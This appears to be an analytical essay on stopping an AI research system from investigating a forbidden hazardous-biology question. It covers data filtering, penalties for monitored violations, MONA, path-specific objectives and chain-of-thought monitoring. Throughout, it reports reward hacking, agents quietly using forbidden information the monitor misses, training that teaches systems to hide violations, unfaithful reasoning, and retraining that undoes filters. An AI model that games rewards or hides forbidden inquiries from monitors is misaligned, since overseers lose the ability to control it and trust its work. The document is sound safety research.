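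Each further layer makes the proof only moderately longer but adds another exponential to the number it can reach. A fairly short proof with lemmas can therefore reach a tower such as 2^(2^(2^(2^…))), while a proof without lemmas needs at least that many steps to reach the same number. No tower of fixed height limits the growth in general, because a longer proof with more layers will exceed it. Buss shows that the tower's height can nearly match the nesting depth of "if", "every" and the other logical words in the lemmas. This is close to the known upper limit, so removing logically simple lemmas can't lengthen a proof nearly as much as removing complicated ones.

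In *Don't eliminate cut*, the philosopher George Boolos (1984) used the result to argue against systems of logic that do without lemmas. He gave an inference whose derivation takes about a page with lemmas, but without them nobody could finish writing it out in the lifetime of the universe. A system rewarded for answering would gain nothing by attempting the derivation without lemmas, although that derivation exists and breaks no rule.

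Boolos later described an inference for which lemmas alone don't make the proof manageable. Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, reports that any standard first-order derivation of it contains more symbols than an exponential tower of 64 twos. In second-order logic, which can also make general statements about properties of numbers, the proof is short enough to write down. Here, the first-order proof is so long because of a restriction on the kind of concept it may use.

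These restrictions are far broader than the laboratory's ban on one subject. If the rules forbade only the lemma about jumps of 2^x, a proof could use jumps of 3^x and be about as short. If they forbade every lemma about long jumps, the proof would have to go one number at a time. A narrow ban often makes a question only slightly harder to answer because a close substitute remains, but the substitute may reveal much the same thing as the forbidden inquiry. Banning the substitutes too gives more protection but makes the question harder to answer.

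The worst case also doesn't show how much longer proofs in ordinary mathematics would be without lemmas. In the exchange Heck was replying to, the logician Harvey Friedman says that finding familiar theorems with a proven blow-up is still an open problem. Removing the lemmas from a known proof may make it enormous, but the same theorem may have an entirely different proof without lemmas that is not enormous.

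Mathematicians did find a different proof of the prime number theorem. Under the theorem, the number of primes up to N is approximately N divided by the natural logarithm of N, with a relative error that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896 using complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, although the theorem's statement involves no complex numbers. In 1921, the number theorist G. H. Hardy thought it extraordinarily unlikely that anyone would find a proof without such methods. In 1949, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published elementary proofs, which avoid complex analysis.

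If a laboratory in 1921 had forbidden a system to study complex analysis, experts would have told it that there was probably no permitted route to the theorem. The laboratory should be similarly cautious about virologists who say that nobody can forecast strains of V without studying its spread. However, it took 53 years to find the other route, and Selberg and Erdős already knew that the theorem was true. A system that has only permitted methods from the start does not have that advantage. (Elementary also doesn't mean easy, and the 1949 proofs are quite intricate.)

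Gentzen's theorem guarantees a permitted route because the axioms already determine the answer, however long it takes to derive. Empirical research has no such guarantee, because the permitted data about V may not determine which vaccine will work. Two accounts of the virus might agree with every permitted observation and still predict different strains next winter. If the only experiment that would tell them apart is forbidden, no amount of calculation will show which is right.

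On the other hand, a forecast can be slightly worse and still be useful, unlike a proof, which either establishes its theorem or doesn't. Forbidding an experiment may therefore create very little pressure to run it anyway, even if it has no exact substitute.

### Science without models of people

Some AI safety researchers have considered excluding a much larger subject, namely people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and MIRI, call for more research on powerful AI systems that don't model human preferences, judgement or thinking. Such a system might prove theorems or design materials without learning what people are like.

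Their main reason is that a system's work is harder to check when the system has a detailed model of its reviewers. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city and reviewers like the design. Their approval is fairly good evidence that the design is good if the AI knows nothing about them, but an AI with a detailed model of them may have found a design that only looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, which makes the score a worse measure of how well the student knows the material.

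The other reasons mostly concern what happens if the developers make a mistake. An AI that pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous if it can predict which loopholes people will overlook and how to manipulate people. If the developers accidentally reverse the sign of its objective, so that it minimises what it should maximise, the result is probably worse when the objective concerns human preferences than when it concerns solving puzzles. Other actors could also put pressure on an AI that cares about human values by threatening what people value. Finally, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, or might behave like an agent with its own aims, although Kumar and Garrabrant think that modelling people only slightly increases the second risk.

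They acknowledge that a system is harder to use if it doesn't understand people. People usually leave things out when they specify a task, and a system that understands them can fill in what they meant. Without that understanding, someone has to turn each useful task into a precise problem that doesn't depend on human preferences. Even then, the solution may be hard to use well. If a system can prove any theorem or manufacture anything atom by atom, people still have to work out how to use that ability to make the future better. Some tasks may also go better if the system copies aspects of human thinking.

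Completely excluding information about people is also hard. A transport network is built for people, so its specification contains information about them, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in an artificially generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But a research system trained that way would lose the human writing from which it learns most of its science.

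In 2020, Evan Hubinger included a version of the idea, called STEM AI, among 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Developers would train a model only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and use tools to check its internal workings for reasoning about other subjects. This would rule out most work that involves people directly, such as advising or negotiating, but may preserve much of the value of automated research.

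The vaccine question would be awkward for such a system because the strains of V that circulate next winter depend partly on how many people accept a vaccine, how often they travel and whom they meet. A STEM AI would need to be given these facts as plain numbers, or it would forecast less well. It could also investigate which changes help V spread, since that is biology. Excluding people and excluding a dangerous part of science are separate bans with their own drawbacks.

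Human judgement of the answers can bring the excluded subject back. Suppose developers build 100 versions of the transport system, of which 10 produce good designs and 90 produce flawed ones. Reviewers accept all the good designs and catch nine in ten of the flawed ones, so 9 of the 19 designs they accept are flawed. This can happen even if none of the systems model the reviewers, because the developers' selection favours flaws that reviewers miss.

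Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem but think such selection creates less pressure than a system that itself searches for something reviewers will like. If systems that modelled the reviewers could get 60 per cent of the flawed designs accepted, 54 flawed designs would pass along with the 10 good ones.

Rewarding answers makes the problem worse if people decide the reward. "What will the reviewers accept?" becomes an instrumental subquestion, and training can teach the system to answer it even if the training data contains no facts about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing methods might work with purely algorithmic feedback instead of human feedback. For the vaccine, the nearest equivalent would be to wait for the winter and reward the system based on the protection measured.

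### Biology without the hazardous part

Kumar and Garrabrant could only argue about the loss of usefulness, but O'Brien and colleagues measured it for a different subject, hazardous biology. They trained several language models of the same size from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered that subject out of the text for some of them. The first stage of training used 500 billion tokens of general text, and the second used 50 billion that included more scientific material.

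In both stages, the strong filter removed every document flagged by a list of 6,178 terms. The weak filter used the same list, but in the second stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and could restore them. The researchers also filled the gaps in that stage with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, so that the models would still train on a similar amount of science. Even the most elaborate filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

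The researchers measured the loss of hazardous knowledge using harmless questions on related subjects, each with four possible answers. In the multiple-choice version, they gave the model all four answers together. In the separate-answer version, they gave it each answer without the others and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either version.

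| Filter | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, separate answers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Classifier review in both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

All the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the separate-answer test, but on the multiple-choice test they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that may be test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original version of the test, and although O'Brien and colleagues removed many questions that models could answer from the options alone, other clues may remain.

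The general scores barely fell. The average was higher with the weak filter, but almost all of the rise came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The other three scores hardly changed, so the higher average doesn't mean that filtering made the model more capable overall.

For a vaccine laboratory, the effect on harmless biology close to the filtered subject matters more. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous subject. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded the field to which the vaccine question belongs.

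The word list also suggests a loss there. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "viral evolution", "memory b cells" and "virological surveillance", and any two listed terms were enough to flag a document. The strong filter would therefore remove many papers a system needs to choose a vaccine. The classifier could restore some of them, but only the weak filter used it, as a second stage.

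The experiment has other limits. The models were small and had little training by current standards, and the tests measured factual recall instead of research. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed knowledge with deliberately incorrect biology, the filtered models' scores on the hazard test often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. If so, a small change in the score doesn't necessarily mean a small change in knowledge.

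O'Brien and colleagues largely stopped the filtered models from using hazardous facts supplied in a prompt by adding circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. A research system trained this way might also become unable to use legitimate papers whose subjects are too close to the forbidden one, which could be a considerable loss. No combination of defences the team tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with the relevant passage.

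Models trained on biological sequences provide more direct evidence about nearby questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers filtered its training data because of possible misuse. The filtering made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse on other proteins. Vaccine designers need these predictions to judge whether a mutated strain will escape a vaccine. An average over all proteins could make the loss in performance look small even though most of it is on the proteins that matter for V.

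The same work discusses Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Further training on the missing genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so its results don't show how much the filter reduced its performance.

More precise filtering can reduce the unintended loss of ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It finds the same loss of medical ability with less harm to other abilities. Filtering also weakened medical ability more in larger models, which is encouraging if the aim is to keep a model ignorant of the subject, but less so if a laboratory needs the model to answer questions close to it.

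Glarou and Jaggi found a similar trade-off when they actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. The suppression also damaged the models' knowledge of biology. Applying it only to medical tokens reduced this damage but made the medical knowledge easier to restore. Their models are small, and medicine isn't a hazardous subject, so the trade-off may differ for a large model and a subject like the spread of V.

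The absolute figures also show how quickly a system could recover if the laboratory kept training it as it worked. After filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. With suppression, it needed about 2.1 million, still only 0.01 per cent of the amount used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood far more retraining, but they were larger and were tested differently.

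One way to keep the lost abilities available is to make two models, a full one for trusted researchers and a restricted one for everyone else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that a developer could restore the filtered material with fairly few resources, while an outsider would still need many. Another technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer can remove from the public version. Having two models makes sense when the concern is misuse by the public, but here the laboratory wants to stop its own research system from investigating spread. If it switches to the full model whenever the restricted one fails, it lifts the ban for the same questions that the ban makes hard to answer.

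Like hiding surveillance data, filtering can increase the pressure to search for the missing information. Suppose an unfiltered system chooses the right vaccine 70 per cent of the time. A forbidden search about the spread of V would raise this only to 72 per cent, because the system already knows most of what it would find. A filtered system might start at 60 per cent and reach 71 per cent with the same search, so the filter has raised the pressure from 0.02 to 0.11. If filtering makes success very unlikely without the search, training that keeps only successful attempts can favour the search even more strongly than one would expect from these figures.

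## Judging each step instead of only the answer

If a laboratory cannot keep its system from knowing how V spreads, it can still try to make investigating the subject unrewarding. It could keep rewarding the system for its answer and subtract a penalty whenever a monitor catches a forbidden inquiry. Process-based training instead rewards each step independently of the answer. An overseer (a person or another model) scores the step by whether it looks worthwhile and permitted, and the step earns nothing extra if it later turns out to be useful.

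### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a right answer earns R, and a forbidden inquiry raises the system's chance of being right from s_P to s_F. A monitor catches the inquiry with probability d, and each catch costs the system a penalty, P. On average the inquiry brings in (s_F − s_P) × R and costs d × P, so the penalty deters it only if

*d × P > (s_F − s_P) × R*

If a monitor catches half of all forbidden inquiries, the penalty must exceed 0.1 of the reward for a right answer on the easy question described earlier, where the two routes were 5 percentage points apart. On the hard question with almost no permitted route, the gap was 49 points, so the penalty must exceed 0.98 of the reward. A penalty of 0.2 would work when a laboratory tested it on easy questions, but would fail on the hard question, which is the one that matters. The laboratory can't calculate the right penalty in advance,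 because it would have to know how much the forbidden inquiry would help.

A very large penalty can fail as a remedy because monitors also raise false alarms. If this one flags 10 per cent of permitted attempts, deterrence depends on the difference between the rates at which it flags forbidden and permitted attempts, so the hard question needs a penalty above 0.49 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.2. A permitted attempt then loses about 0.12 on average to false alarms and gains only 0.01 from its small chance of success, so the system would do best to attempt nothing.

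The laboratory could also withhold the reward for the answer whenever it catches a forbidden inquiry. This would be enough on the easy question, because the forbidden route would then earn 0.475 on average and the permitted route 0.90. On the hard question, the forbidden route would still earn 0.25 on average and the permitted route only 0.01, so the laboratory would need a further penalty of 0.48.

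If developers train only on successes, discarding the attempts that the monitor catches does surprisingly little to stop forbidden attempts from becoming more common. On the hard question, 25 per cent of forbidden attempts would succeed without being caught, while 1 per cent of permitted attempts would succeed. One round of selection would raise the share of forbidden attempts from 1 to about 20 per cent, compared with 34 per cent without a monitor. The monitor would have to catch at least 98 per cent of forbidden attempts to stop their share from growing. Training against a monitor can also teach a system to hide forbidden attempts, so the monitor may catch fewer of them than it did before training.

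### Approval in place of results

Under process-based training, the vaccine system proposes a question before pursuing it. The overseer might give "Which strains did last winter's samples contain?" a score of 0.8 and "Which changes make V spread more easily?" a score of 0. If the system pursues the second question anyway and the finding settles which vaccine to choose, the score is still 0. This reward doesn't depend on the 49-point gap, so the laboratory doesn't need to know the gap's size.

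However, the reward still depends on the overseer's opinion of which questions are worth asking, and the overseer can make mistakes. Suppose it recognises a certain forbidden question only half of the time, giving it 0 when it does and 0.9 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.45. The system does better with a permitted question that earns 0.8. But if the best permitted question left looks weak and earns 0.3, the forbidden question earns more reward on average. So some pressure to ask forbidden questions can remain when the research question is hard, though it now depends on how useful the inquiry looks to the overseer, not on how useful it is.

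In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the general case for this kind of training on behalf of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They observe that people often trust a result because they understand how someone produced it. Engineers had not watched a series of similar telescopes succeed, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. People would trust process-based systems for the same reason, since these systems break a long task into short steps that each make sense independently.

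One of their examples is a system that answers questions by searching the web. In the process-based version, developers train three networks separately on human demonstrations or feedback: one turns questions into search queries, another picks relevant extracts and a third summarises. In an intermediate version, the system learns whatever query strategies lead to highly rated final answers. The search agents whose queries became less safe after answer-only training were at or near the outcome-based end of this range.

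Ought gives two reasons for preferring the process-based version. It works on tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time, such as forecasting the long-term consequences of vaccines, and it gives the system no outcome measure to game. The first reason clearly applies to the vaccine question.

Scoring steps does not remove the pressure to ask forbidden questions if training still adds the scores to a reward for the answer. Suppose asking a forbidden question lowers the system's approval score by 0.3 but raises its expected reward for the answer by 0.49. The total goes up by 0.19, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours asking the question. Zhan and colleagues' query reward has this weakness in principle, since they added it to the reward for the answer.

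### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep later rewards from reaching earlier steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and the team worked at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action according to its own reward plus the rewards expected to follow. MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's opinion:

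*score of a step = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps later*

Training then adjusts the step only to raise this score. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from what the overseer considers promising. The overseer must not base its estimate on what happened afterwards. In the vaccine case, a correct final answer could still earn a reward, but that reward would train only the step in which the system chose the answer.

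MONA targets what its developers call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. A forbidden inquiry usually has this structure, because the system earns nothing for a finding about V until it uses that finding in an answer. The exception is an inquiry that happens in the same step as the answer, for example in one long stretch of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to use steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

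The researchers tested the method in three artificial settings, using the same scores for ordinary training and MONA. One setting closely resembles the vaccine case. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to decide on invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The forbidden information was very useful because the researchers had constructed the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time.

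The agent given ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

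One experiment suggests that the monitor didn't cause the ordinary agent's silence about nationality. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still didn't mention it. They think the model was already disposed not to. The value of the forbidden information was enough to produce the violation, whatever the monitor did.

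In another setting, the same kind of model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning a reward for each test the code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they suspect that this affected training in subtle ways.)

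The last setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and could earn it twice by obstructing the camera that ended the task. A fully myopic agent did the task as intended, while agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to cheat. The myopic agent did worse when the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, but even with a lot of noise, an agent with some intermediate horizon performed well without cheating.

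The benefit can easily disappear. In one variation of the loan setting, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish each task and used the result as the approval score. The agent's decisions began to depend on nationality again. A vaccine laboratory could make the same mistake without noticing if it recorded which questions had preceded correct forecasts and trained its overseer to approve of similar ones. The overseer's approval would then bring back part of the answer reward.

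Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They expected developers to be able to notice and correct most reward hacking for a while, and thought MONA was not yet worth the loss of performance. But they made an exception for a safety property that developers care about strongly and cannot fully monitor, and the ban on studying spread fits that description fairly well. Their advice also dates from January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

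### Removing one path to the reward

Another method still rewards the answer but removes the incentive to reach it in one particular way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from causal influence diagrams, which are also used to identify facts with value of information. In such a diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to the reward. The method trains the agent as if that chain were cut.

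They use it for what they call delicate parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to get the reward of 10.

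Under a path-specific objective, training calculates the reward for each action as though the person stayed where they were. The short path is then worthless, so the agent has no incentive to clear it and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, the agent will use the short path.

For the vaccine system, the delicate part could be what the system knows about the spread of V. Training would score each inquiry by the answer the system would have given if that knowledge had not changed. If a forbidden inquiry raised the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 75 per cent, training would treat the chance as still 60. A laboratory could approximate this by removing findings about spread from the system's notes and rewarding the answer of a copy that never saw them. The reward would exclude the gain from the forbidden inquiry, however hard the question was, and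 the laboratory would not have to calculate a penalty.

This version of the idea requires separating knowledge about spread from everything else, which is as difficult as it is for an epistemic exclusion. Even with a clear diagram, experiments generally can't measure the effect along a single path over several time steps, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to draw the diagram and decide what counts as delicate.

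The delicate part must also be stable, meaning that it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody has an incentive to change it. In a test on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user, where the users' tastes were treated as delicate, the method slowed the drift in tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Knowledge about V is probably unstable in the same way, so a system with no incentive to study spread would still learn something about it from ordinary surveillance data.

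### Separate answers to separate questions

An overseer can judge subquestions only if the system states them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests factored decomposition, a procedure that makes a model state its subquestions. The model writes a list of subquestions, answers each one in a fresh context without seeing the original question or the rest of the list, and uses the answers to revise the list. Once it has enough answers, it uses them to answer the original question.

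They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, and with a halfway version in which the model writes subquestions and answers in one continuous text. The model was built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. The test had 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

| Method | Correct answers | Final answer changes after someone inserts mistakes into the reasoning | Change in accuracy when the prompt contains misleading cues |
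|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

A model that keeps its answer after someone has corrupted its reasoning probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. By this measure, both kinds of decomposition made the written steps a better guide to how the model reached its answer. Only answering the subquestions in separate contexts made the model less likely to be swayed by misleading cues, and it lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with chain of thought. The model is very old, so the trade-off may be quite different for current systems.

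The procedure lets a laboratory enforce its ban by having a reviewer strike out forbidden subquestions before anyone answers them. A model given only "Does design 1 protect against strain 3?" also has little reason to investigate spread, because it isn't told what the answer is for. But the model that writes the list has that information, and two harmless answers can still combine into a forbidden finding in the final step, which brings all the answers together.

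### Screening in Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a working research system with checks along the way. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents built on the Gemini model generate, criticise and improve hypotheses. The hypotheses compete in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The agents can search the web, and scientists can redirect the work while it is under way. In laboratory tests, the system has helped to identify existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia.

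Co-Scientist checks both the research goal and the hypotheses it generates for safety. In a preliminary test, its developers gave it 1,200 adversarial goals and slightly over 2,000 safe ones, and it passed every check. This is a good result, but a system that fails about once in 400 attempts could still pass 1,200 in a row, and a determined attacker would not choose goals at random.

The vaccine laboratory's goal is harmless, though. The test varied the goals, so it provides little evidence about forbidden questions that come up while answering a safe one. Checking the hypotheses helps more. It could catch the claim that a certain change helps V spread if the system proposed it as a separate hypothesis. But an agent could look into spread while improving a hypothesis about which vaccine will work, and that hypothesis could pass the check and win the tournament because of what the agent found.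 To prevent that, the laboratory would also have to check the searches and debates that come before a hypothesis.

### What overseers can judge

All of these checks depend on someone recognising a forbidden inquiry, and overseers will sometimes miss one, such as an ordinary-looking test whose result only the system can foresee. Defenders of MONA can reply that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the danger. A system rewarded for its answer has a reason to choose the test for what it reveals about spread. If the system is rewarded for approval instead, it has a reason to choose the test only if the test looks good on grounds the overseer can see, in which case a careful human researcher might well have run it too.

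This reply is fairly convincing, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA agent can still gain by making the overseer think well of an action. They suggest that the agent could first explain its proposals to help an overseer who doesn't understand them, but they warn that this makes it easier to win approval for a bad step.

Limiting a system to steps that people can appreciate may also hurt its performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by how promising they looked would have marked it down. A vaccine system trained on approval might similarly never learn to ask the strange question that would have made the permitted route work, leaving a wide gap between the routes.

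People can often recognise a good question that they wouldn't have thought of, so requiring their approval need not limit a system to human-level questions. The overseer could also consult a better-informed source, such as a research team or a prediction market. But if the laboratory asked a market which question would most improve the forecast, traders who knew some virology would put a high price on the forbidden one. The laboratory could therefore use the market only to judge whether a question is useful, and would need someone else to decide whether it is allowed.

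Developers may also give up on process-based training because it scores worse. Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better by any single measure, and that machine learning has repeatedly moved in that direction. Ought hopes that process-based systems could stay process-based by rejecting changes that blur the role of each part. A commenter doubts this because the system's maintainers would face strong pressure to optimise for results. The laboratory's staff would probably feel that pressure most when the permitted route had just failed.

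A deeper objection applies to any attempt to train a system out of a particular kind of thought. It is a fact about V that studying spread would improve the forecast, and training the system doesn't change that fact. Training can make the system avoid thoughts that resemble the forbidden ones, but a capable system also has general problem-solving skills, each harmless and useful for permitted work. It can combine these skills in new ways that exploit the same fact without taking any step that resembles what training discouraged. Developers can't remove these skills without ruining the system. On this view, early success at discouraging the forbidden thoughts is weak evidence about what a more capable system will do.

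The argument rests on an imagined case, not an experiment, and its supporters accept that the problem could be solved in principle. One solution is to make the forbidden inquiry useless for the system's aims. Process-based training attempts something like this, because a finding about spread doesn't raise the approval for any step. It succeeds only if the system has learned to pursue approval. If the system has instead learned to pursue right answers, perhaps from earlier training on other questions, the forbidden inquiry would still be useful to it.

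Another reply is that a system could want to respect the ban and use its intelligence to do that as well. It would then look for ways its own plans might break the rule, so its general skills would help the laboratory enforce the ban. Some researchers think rewards and penalties might reliably produce such a desire, and others think they almost certainly won't.

### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers already use monitors that read it for signs of misbehaviour. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that harder questions make this text more revealing, which would help the laboratory. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes their argument as separating tasks that a model can do without written reasoning from those that it can't. On an easy task,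 the text may only justify an answer that the model has already reached internally. When the model needs the text to reach the answer, the steps have to appear in it, and monitors in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues caught nearly all the misbehaviour.

Bürger and colleagues find that this is too simple. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. For each fact, they compared how often the model was right with and without it. If the model is right 50 per cent of the time with the fact and 40 per cent without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. They then had another model judge how often the written reasoning used the fact.

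The researchers considered the reasoning necessary when the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer without it. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct thyroid diagnoses, and a note that a doctor had queried the patient's thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. These facts had only about 7 and 14 per cent of their full effect, respectively, when the researchers added them after the reasoning had settled on an answer, so the influence came mainly through the reasoning.

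The two sets of results may be compatible. A fact can slightly influence many steps that are mainly about something else, but an inquiry that needs a long series of its own steps is harder to leave out of the text. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested the second kind of reasoning. Bürger's group expects such reasoning to be readable but hasn't tested this. The group found failures in four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, but the largest had 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless. The most capable models of 2026 could do better or worse.

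A vaccine system that worked out from scratch which changes help V spread would probably need many steps to do so, and a monitor would have a good chance of seeing them. If monitoring the steps raised the detection rate on the hard question from 50 to 90 per cent, the penalty needed would fall from 0.98 to about 0.54 of the reward. But a system that had already partly learned the answer from its training data could favour strains carrying certain changes, and might never explain why in its reasoning.
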